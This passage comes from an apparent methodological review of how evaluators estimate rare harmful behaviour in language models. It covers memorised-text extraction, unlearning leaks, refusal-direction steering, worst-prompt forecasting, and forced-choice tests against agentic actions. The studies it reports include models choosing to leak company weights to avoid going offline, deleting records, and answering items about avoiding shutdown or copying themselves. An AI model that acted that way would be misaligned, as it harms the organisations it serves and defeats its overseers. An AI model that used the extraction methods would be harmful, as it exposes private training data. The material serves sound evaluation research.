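| Probability per use | Chance in 100 uses | Chance in 1,000 uses | Chance in 10,000 uses |
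|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model shows a behaviour with probability 0.001 per response, a test of 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, but the behaviour is almost certain to occur at least once in 10,000 uses.

An evaluator who sees no "Yes" in n samples can be 95% confident that the probability of "Yes" is below about 3/n. After 100 samples that limit is 3%, which still allows 300 deletions in 10,000 uses. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a "Yes". Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 100,000 samples.

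For a one-word answer, the token probability gives the rate in a single pass, but most harmful behaviour takes whole sentences, which a model can word in many ways.

### The probability of one exact text

Sometimes the exact wording is what matters, as when a model repeats a phone number from its training data. The usual test for this gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next part exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used the text's log-probability instead. If the model writes the text with probability p on each try, an attacker who wants a chance c of getting it at least once needs

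n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. In one of their examples, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage, then failed because the correct next token was only the second most likely. With sampling, the model wrote the whole passage 16.2% of the time. An attacker would need about six tries on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success.

They applied this to 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens could extract at most 9.04%, however many tries the attacker made, because this setting can never produce a passage that contains a token outside the top 40. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

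Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. When an email counts only if the attacker has at least an even chance of extracting it, sampling from the smaller model took more than 17 tries to approach the greedy rate. The decoding method also changed which of two models looked worse, since Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but a lower rate with sampling at every number of tries.

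With enough tries, a model might write a passage by chance without having memorised it. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. Even with a very large number of tries, fewer than 1% of these emails had at least a 10% chance of being produced, compared with over 5% of the training emails.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) extends the method to books by moving a window through the text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that can fill in tokens out of order.

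Exact matching still misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts these too. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, this raised the share of Wikipedia passages at risk of extraction from 1.42% to 2.57%, and for some passages it raised the probability of extraction from 0 to over 0.85. Estimating this probability reliably by sampling could take about 100,000 samples per passage, so the study used a form of beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step instead of one. This gives a lower limit on the probability with about as much compute as 20 samples.

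The undercount can be far larger for behaviour that an agent can word in many ways. Suppose it could use any of 500 sentences to agree to delete the record, each with a probability of 0.00001. Estimating the rate from the log-probability of one sentence would give one in 100,000, but the agent agrees once in every 200 uses.

### Information that a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The information appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but sampling still produced correct answers.

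For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The limit also depends on the number of samples, so these questions did not necessarily leak more than 10% of the time. With no leaks in 20 samples, for example, the 95% limit is still 14%.

On a set of questions about fictitious authors, the average leakage for two unlearning methods was about the same with greedy decoding as with sampling. But the sampled answers varied widely, and some revealed much more than the average. In a separate test of harmful requests, Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 replies to a single request from each of three models. For all three models, the average reply was more harmful than the greedy one.

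Scholten and colleagues reduced leaks by training the model to give less varied answers to the questions it was meant to forget. *Leak@k* (2025) objects that unlearning should preserve variety while preventing the sensitive answers. It also criticises them for averaging leakage over single replies, because an attacker can ask repeatedly. Comparing models by this average can hide differences in how much such an attacker would learn. Suppose one model leaks on half of its questions with probability 0.5 and never on the rest, while another leaks on every question with probability 0.25. Both average 0.25 per reply, but after ten tries per question an attacker would have the answers to about 50% of the first model's questions and 94% of the second's.

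### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often rare harmful replies appear when someone repeats the same request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and used another model to judge the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
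|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than this on Olmo's replies, but other models' replies may be harder to judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can affect their estimates.

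Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. The evaluator samples from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the modification. With k sampled replies xᵢ, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives the reply xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the modified model gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p/q is the weight.

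Suppose the probability of answering "Yes" to deleting the record is 0.001 under the original model and 0.5 under the modified one. Each "Yes" then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 100 samples from the modified model, about 50 are "Yes", which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The standard error is 0.0001, and matching it by sampling from the original model would take about 100,000 samples. The reduction in samples is smaller with full replies because their weights vary, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate.

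Angell and colleagues built the modified model by comparing the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave a direction associated with refusal, which they partly removed from the activations as the model generated text. They could also blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, each token has the same probability as under the original model, so the rest of the reply doesn't affect the weight. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

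For most requests, 1,000 samples from the modified model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, the paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 0.0001 with 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to ordinary questions, with the largest reduction in samples when the behaviour was rarest.

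Importance sampling can fail if the modified model misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies begin with a legal disclaimer, and the modified model almost never writes one. Most runs would miss those replies and estimate about half the true rate, with no sign of a problem. The estimate is correct on average only because a rare run would include one such reply with a very large weight. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but makes this mismatch worse.

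The comparison with direct sampling also left out requests that had no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to models that reason before answering, but didn't test this. Each sample's weight would then include the probability of its whole chain of thought, and small differences per token could add up over thousands of tokens, making the sample weights very uneven.

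### Rare replies and rare prompts

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses may have the same small probability on every prompt, or it may occur every time on one prompt in 100,000. Repeatedly sampling one prompt can reveal a behaviour spread across all prompts, but not one concentrated in prompts the evaluator hasn't tried.

In real use, the risk of a harmful reply probably varies widely with how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording.

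Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that only rare prompts produce. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt either produced a chosen token or didn't, and they estimated the share of random prompts that did. Their three models had one, two and four layers, far fewer than widely used models have. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each type to find the true shares, and selected tokens with shares between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

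"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling favours prompts likely to produce the token, then reweights the results to correct for that choice. The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary prompts, without searching for one that produces the token. One such method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two.

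Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in this result. Importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces the token and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which is impossible when those probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu introduced a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero and lets the user set the penalty for estimates that are too low.

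They also proposed a method that divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be divided into six steps with a probability of 0.1 each. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates variations of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might accept that bias. Neither method has been tested on a large model with realistic prompts.

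### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combined both kinds of rarity. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. But a few prompts often account for much of the risk, so the researchers tried to forecast how high the largest elicitation probability would be among many more prompts than they had tested. The procedure is:

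1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.

2. Convert each one to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the share of test prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next and so on.

4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × s + b.

5. For n future prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives s = −(ln n + b)/a.

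6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The largest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assumed this pattern and tested whether it gave good forecasts.

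Suppose the line passes through a probability of 0.000001 for the top one in 100 prompts and 0.0001 for the top one in 1,000. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by two thirds:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

Their main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject, and they used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the log-probability of one prewritten harmful answer per subject, which, as they point out, misses correct answers that are worded differently.

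The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 powers of ten. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Each extreme-value forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so it depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

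In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a relevant keyword. They forecast the probability of such a reply on the worst of up to 10,000 prompts, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst future prompt would match the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47. Keyword probabilities were often much higher than those of an exact answer, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

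Jones and colleagues also tested a forced choice closer to the record-deletion item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the unwanted answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They warn that these answers may not match what the model does in open-ended use.

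Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates for whole replies, without choosing an exact answer in advance. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the chance that the riskiest of a larger set of rewordings would exceed a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably included versions of nearly every request. Predicting the risk of new requests could be harder.

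Both forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks this assumption, and ordinary users can break it too by using the model for something new. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release with the prompts people send.

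## Checking the readout against sampled behaviour

Jones and colleagues warn that forced-choice answers may not match open-ended behaviour, and the same warning applies to every readout that avoids sampling. To measure any mismatch, the evaluator has to sample responses to some of the test items under the conditions of real use and compare them with the readout. This brings back some sampling noise, but only for those items, and the evaluator can work out in advance how much noise to expect.

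### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator has 200 forced-choice items like the record-deletion item and wants to know whether the model's probabilities on them describe how it behaves as an agent that can open and delete files.

1. Run the readout on all 200 items and choose some from each part of its range, for example eight at random from each fifth. Record how many of the 200 fall in each fifth, because an average for the whole test has to weight the five groups accordingly.

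2. Give the model the chosen items as users would, with the product's instructions, tools, temperature and reasoning settings, and without the list of answers. Sample each item about 30 times and save the complete replies.

3. Label each reply as harmful, refusing or neither. "Neither" covers an agent that asks a question, does something harmless or stops before it decides. The person or model doing the labelling should not know the readout's result, and a second person should label some of the replies as a check.

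4. Compare the readout with the labelled replies in three ways: by level (how often the model does harm), by order (on which items it does more) and by the size of effects (how much a change in the prompt matters).

The evaluator should decide before step 2 how large a disagreement would rule out the claim they want to make.

Saving the sampled replies makes it easier to find out why they disagree with the readout. In their audit of cybersecurity tests, Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new marking rule to stored replies, from re-generation, which produces new replies after a change to the prompt or settings. Because re-scoring uses the same replies, any change in the score comes from the marking rule. An evaluator who finds a disagreement can re-score first, which takes little effort, before looking for a cause in the model.

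### Splitting the harmful rate

Jaipersaud and Creager use the same three labels to split the rate that safety tests usually report:

harmful rate = resolution rate × harmful share

The resolution rate is the share of replies that either take the harmful action or refuse to. The harmful share is the share of those replies that take the harmful action. If an agent deletes the record in 6 of 30 runs, refuses in 9 and does something else in 15, the resolution rate is 0.5, the harmful share is 0.4 and the harmful rate across all runs is 0.2.

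A forced-choice probability rescaled to two answers always has a resolution rate of 1, because the rescaling excludes every other outcome. The comparable quantity in the samples is therefore the harmful share, which is the fraction of resolved samples that are harmful. An agent with a forced-choice probability of 0.4 and a harmful rate of 0.2 may have exactly the preference the readout indicates but fail to reach a decision half the time.

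To combine several items, the evaluator should add up the counts before dividing. The formula does not hold if the evaluator averages the items' harmful shares instead, and an item on which the agent never reached a decision has no harmful share to average.

### Comparing level, order and effects

The following results are invented. Each row covers eight items with 30 replies each.

| Average forced-choice probability | Resolution rate | Harmful share | Harmful rate |
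|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The readout ranks the groups correctly, since those with higher probabilities also have higher harmful rates, but it overestimates how often harm occurs. It averages 0.50, while the harmful rate averages 0.26. Part of the gap comes from unresolved runs, but the harmful share is also below the forced-choice probability in every row. An evaluator could use this readout to identify the most worrying items, but not to report that the agent destroys evidence half the time.

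Fitting a curve to the table and using it to correct the other 160 items can work if the evaluator checks the curve on items that were not used to fit it. The curve would apply only to this model in these settings.

To check effects, which the table does not cover, the evaluator has to compare the change in the readout with the change in the sampled rate between paired prompts, such as the item with an internal audit and the item with an external one. If the changes are measured in log-odds, an item with no harmful replies in 30 samples has sampled log-odds of minus infinity. A regression that pools the items avoids this problem.

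### How precise the comparison can be

With K samples of an item whose true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/K):

| Samples | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

At a rate of 0.5, 30 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.68. That is too wide to confirm a readout on a single item, so the check has to combine many items. If 40 items have evenly spread rates, sampling each one 30 times estimates their average rate with a standard error of 0.012.

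This figure applies only to those 40 items. To generalise to similar items, the evaluator also has to account for how much the gap between readout and behaviour varies between items. If that gap has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average gap is 0.026 with 40 items and 30 samples each. Spreading the same 1,200 replies over 120 items, with ten samples each, lowers it to 0.018.

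Sampling noise also lowers the correlation between the readout and the measured rates. If the items' true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a readout that gave every rate exactly would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the rates measured from 30 samples, 0.91 with those from ten and 0.58 with those from one. If the true rates all lay between 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation with 30 samples would be only 0.57. This is why the procedure draws items from the whole range. However, a set containing only items with very low or very high rates can give a high correlation even if the readout can't order items with rates in between.

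The effects of prompt changes are the hardest to check. If a change lowers the rate from 0.50 to 0.30, the difference measured with 30 samples of each version has a standard error of 0.12. Averaging over 40 such pairs reduces the standard error to 0.02, so the evaluator can check the average effect but not the effect on any one item.

A sample this small can't check the readout for rare behaviour. Finding no harm in 30 replies to each of eight items is consistent with an average rate of up to about 1.2%, so the result can't be used to distinguish a readout of 0.001 from one of 0.00001.

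### Disagreements on benchmarks

A readout that matches sampled behaviour on one model may not match it on another, so it needs checking on each. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, log-probability scores were close to generated ones for a typical model but far off for at least one. The rule for extracting answers also affected models unevenly, changing the scores of eight of the ten, with a median difference of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

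The differences are also large enough to change how the models rank. Berriche and colleagues applied the same pipeline settings to all eight benchmarks, as far as the tasks allowed, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) looked at individual questions. He gave 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four formats with six option orders, the model generated an answer to a prompt that listed the options. In the other two, he scored each option by its average log-probability per token.

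The results varied widely between configurations. Gemma4-31b scored 88.0% in the reference configuration, which listed the options by letter, and 30.6% in its worst one. Mixtral-8x7b came eleventh in the reference configuration and first in one of the likelihood configurations, where it led by only three questions. Changing from the reference to another configuration reversed about 29% of the pairwise rankings on average.

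To find out which choice mattered most, Parupudi changed the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method separately. For each, he counted the questions that a model answered correctly in every version:

| Model | Reference accuracy | Correct in every order | Correct in every format | Correct with every scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 80.3% | 41.2% | 21.3% |
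| Llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 68.9% | 44.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemma4-12b | 80.0% | 67.3% | 37.3% | 17.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 41.1% | 39.2% | 37.0% |

Averaged over all 12 models, the result held for 60% of questions when the order changed, 40% when the format changed and 31% when the scoring changed. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most.

### When the prompt changes along with the readout

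That conclusion doesn't follow, because the likelihood configurations also used a different kind of prompt. The reference prompt contains the question, the four options and an instruction to answer with a letter. Both likelihood prompts contain only the question, followed by "Answer:", and the software scores the text of each option as a separate continuation, so the options never appear together in the model's input. The comparison therefore changes both the readout and the task, and either could have caused the drop.

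The missing list of options seems the more likely cause of the drop in Parupudi's data, because neither the control experiment by Bondielli and colleagues nor Verma's tests on Qwen3-14B suggest that reading probabilities is enough to cause a large drop. Separating the two causes would require reading the letter probabilities after the prompts that list the options, and having the models generate answers to the prompts that don't.

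The marking of the generated answers was also flawed. The software allowed eight tokens for each reply, looked for a letter or digit, and marked the question wrong if it found neither. It also converted each reply to capitals before looking for a letter from A to D, so it would take the "a" in "This is a hard question" for answer A. The best model scored about 63% when the same options had digits instead of letters. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to lost knowledge and how much to failed marking. Parupudi's published records include how often the software found no answer, so other researchers could check.

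His most striking claim is that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tie on the questions both answer stably, and that unstable questions account for 95.7% of the average gap between them. But a question counts as stable only if the model is right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, so a single bad configuration makes most questions unstable. Gemma4-31b scored 30.6% in its worst configuration, so it can't be right in all 26 on more than 30.6% of questions. At least 65% of its correct answers in the reference configuration therefore count as unstable, whatever happened in the other 24. Only 75 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both of the top two models.

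The study is still good evidence that evaluators need to describe fully how they obtained a score. It can't show which readout is closer to sampled behaviour, because it generated every answer with greedy decoding and used only exam questions.

### From a chosen letter to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager compared forced choices with actions. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one, the model's goal is to avoid ten minutes offline, and it can only do so by sending the company's model weights to an unauthorised outsider. The model is prompted to answer A or B, and a positive logit margin means the letter for the harmful option is more likely. They averaged the margins over five wordings and both orders of the options.

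In separate comparisons, the model had judged which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit. Scores fitted to those judgements explained 56% of the variation in the margins that Jaipersaud and Creager had held out. The margin moved towards harm when the goal was more important or the harm was milder. This shows that the forced choices have a structure, but it only compares forced choices with each other.

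To connect the choices to behaviour, they ran a test in two stages. The model first answers with a letter. A new message then tells it to act and offers two tools, one that does the harm and one that declines. In some runs the model's own sampled letter stayed in the conversation, and in others the researchers inserted a letter. With w as the probability of choosing harm, the probability of a harmful action is

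P(harmful action) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) × w

Here q₁ is the probability of a harmful action after the harmful letter, and q₀ is the probability after the refusing letter. The letters and actions were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so w is 1/(1 + exp(−d/0.7)), where d is the margin. The formula is true by definition. The experiment measures q₀ and q₁ and tests whether the same two values work for every conflict.

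The fitted probability of the harmful action was 98.1% after the harmful letter and 3.4% after the refusing one. The raw counts were 2,483 harmful actions out of 2,520 after the harmful letter and 71 out of 2,520 after the refusing one. Allowing the two fitted values to differ between conflicts barely improved the predictions. With these values, the formula for the probability of the harmful action becomes 0.034 + 0.947 × w, where w is the probability of choosing the harmful letter, so the two probabilities are nearly equal.

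This result may only show that the model sticks to its earlier answer, even though the prompt said it could reconsider. The letter is already in the conversation when the model acts, and the tools offer the same two outcomes as the letters did.

The inserted letters support this explanation. On 135 of the 252 conflicts, the model almost always chose and carried out the harm when it sampled its own letter. If a preference for harm had caused those actions, the model should often have returned to the harmful action after an inserted refusal. But the whole experiment produced only 71 harmful actions after inserted refusals, a rate of about 5% even if all of them came from these 135 conflicts. The letter in the conversation determined the action almost regardless of what the model would have chosen.

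The range of the conflicts also makes the agreement look stronger. Another 62 conflicts had harmful rates near zero, so only 55, with 30 samples each, test whether the readout gets intermediate rates right. A better test would ask for the tool call straight away, without the question about letters. None of Jaipersaud and Creager's settings does this with the short prompt.

### Adding context, tools and missing facts

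In the rest of their experiment, they removed the earlier choice and found much less agreement. They placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces. When the model still answered with a letter, the rank correlation between its margins with and without the story was 0.69. The short prompts therefore put the conflicts in roughly the same order as the longer ones, but both rankings come from forced choices.

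They then asked the model to describe its next action in a sentence or to make a tool call. In three further settings, the model worked as an agent with a mailbox of eight messages. In the first, it was given a note that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. The second left out the note, so the model had to infer the action from the open messages. In the third, it also had to find and open the messages itself. A language model labelled the results.

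| Setting | Resolution rate | Harmful share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice in a story | 1 (by construction) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Free text in a story | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Tool call in a story | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, action to be inferred | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, facts to be found | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

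Harmful rates on the same conflicts ranged from 3% to 74%. An evaluator with only the forced-choice figure of 0.375 would have underestimated the rate for tool calls by half and overestimated the rate for the last mailbox setting by a factor of 13.

In the conflict about the model weights, the answer depended on the prompt and the response format. The harmful letter had a probability of 0.84 with the short prompt but below 0.001 inside the story. When the model could describe its action in words, however, it chose the harmful action in all ten samples, and it did so again in all ten tool calls.

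The wording of the prompts may explain this. The forced-choice prompt describes the action as transferring proprietary weights to an unauthorised outside party. In free text, the model wrote that it would send the "Orion checkpoint bundle" to the accreditation panel's mailbox. The story did say that the bundle held restricted weights, but the model had to make the connection itself. Listing an answer can therefore reveal that the action is harmful. An evaluator could test this by describing the harmful option in the same neutral terms the model used in its own reply.

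The rise from free text to tool calls may also have more than one cause. Almost all of the rise came from the harmful share, since the resolution rate fell slightly. Jaipersaud and Creager attribute the rise to the form of the response, but the prompts also differed. The free-text prompt explicitly allowed the model to refuse or escalate, while the tool-call prompt offered refusal only as a status option in one of the five tools. The tool-call prompt also included a line about how attempts at the harm would count. These differences could account for part of the 26-point gap.

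In the mailbox settings, the harmful rate fell as the model had more to work out. The last setting is the closest to a realistic agent test, but its 2.8% harmful rate is less reassuring than it sounds because the model mostly finished without dealing with the conflict. 84% of the runs ended with neither the harm nor a refusal, and almost none of these had run out of tool calls. If a more capable model reached a decision as often as this one did when the note named the harmful action, and the same share of its decisions were harmful (0.176), its harmful rate would be 13.5%.

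The fall in the harmful share is less certain than the fall in the resolution rate. When Jaipersaud and Creager accounted for their choice of goals and harms, the intervals for the changes in harmful share included zero. In the last setting, 25 of the 94 conflicts had no resolved runs. The note in the first mailbox setting may also have acted as a recommendation. If so, removing it took away that recommendation as well as making the model infer the action.

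The judge's labels add further uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it on 25. Agreement was only 6 out of 10 in the setting where the model had to infer the action, mainly because the judge counted some polite requests as threats. The judge also labelled each run by how it ended, so a run in which the model tried the harmful action, failed and then refused counted as a refusal. A company deciding whether to give an agent real tools would want to count those attempts separately.

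These results all come from one model, which is now old and answers without a chain of thought, so the figures won't carry over to current systems. But the experiment shows that the agreement in the two-stage test was not a general property of the model.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a different link, between what a model chooses and how well it works. Earlier researchers had found that models choose consistently between outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and some took this as a sign that models have goals of their own. If models do have such goals, they might work harder for outcomes they prefer.

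They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes from four groups: people of different religions, people from different countries, animals, and government policies. They used the choices to fit a utility for each outcome, a score where a larger gap between two outcomes means a more certain choice between them. The utilities were excellent by the usual standards for a readout, correctly predicting 94.4% of choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and group.

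The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each pair of texts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

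Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage, but this is weaker evidence than the overall average. Each combination had only 300 pairs and, because of a strict correction for multiple tests, needed a win rate of roughly 59% to reach significance. The interval around the average does rule out a large effect shared by all models and tasks.

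A result like this means little unless the test could have detected a difference. Zhou and Ackerman checked by changing other parts of the prompt:

| Comparison | Win rate | Significant combinations, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

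Stating a harmful cause lowered the win rate against texts with no stated cause to 40.5%, even excluding outright refusals. So the models could write better or worse texts, the judges could tell the difference, and a stated consequence could affect the result. The plea for effort also made the texts longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The check therefore shows that the test can detect that kind of change in effort, but it may not detect a subtler improvement.

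Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The plea for effort had easily beaten one prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best, but the preferred outcome didn't beat that prompt.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices are no evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it, and that an apparently misaligned preference is not necessarily a safety concern. The first point follows from their results for these models and tasks. The second needs qualifying, because a preference can affect what a model chooses without affecting how well it performs a task. A model that would favour people of one nationality when allocating medical supplies is dangerous even if it writes equally good essays for everyone.

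*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) gives some support for this distinction. When users asked for advice about donations, all five models refused in patterns that matched their preferences. But only two models were slightly more accurate when a task benefited an entity they preferred, while one was slightly less accurate and two showed no effect. On agentic tasks, no model showed a significant effect. Forced choices seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour is itself a choice between the same things, though two studies are not enough to establish a rule.

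### What each result supports

The possible results of a validation lead to different claims:

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Level, order and effects agree | The readout estimates the harmful rate for this model, these settings and similar items | The same holds for another model or product |
| Order agrees, level doesn't | The readout can rank items and choose which ones to sample | The model does harm at the rate the readout gives |
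| Level agrees, order doesn't | The average is right for this set of items | The average will be right for a different mix, or any single item is safe |
| Effects agree, level doesn't | A change in the prompt or training moved behaviour by about the measured amount | The behaviour is now rare enough |
| Readout changes, behaviour doesn't | The model's choice between the listed answers changed | Users will notice a difference |
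| Behaviour changes, readout doesn't | The readout misses something that matters | No change in the readout means no change in risk |
| Most sampled runs are unresolved | The model rarely did the harm in this setting | The model refuses, or would refuse if it understood the situation |

A readout that matches sampled behaviour only on average is easy to misuse. If it is 0.2 too high on half the items and 0.2 too low on the rest, its average is right for that set but will be wrong when one kind of item is more common than the other in the product's use.

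If the readout and the sampled rate disagree, the evaluator should first check the resolution rate, the labels and any difference between the two prompts, since each of these can produce a gap even when the readout is sound. If the gap remains after the evaluator re-scores the saved replies and matches the prompts' wording, the evaluator should report the sampled rate for behaviour in use.

Agreement can also be misleading if the validation repeats part of the readout. If a sampled action matches a forced choice made earlier in the same conversation, this shows that the model is consistent within that conversation. To learn what an agent would do without being asked to choose first, the evaluator has to start a new conversation that contains only the task.
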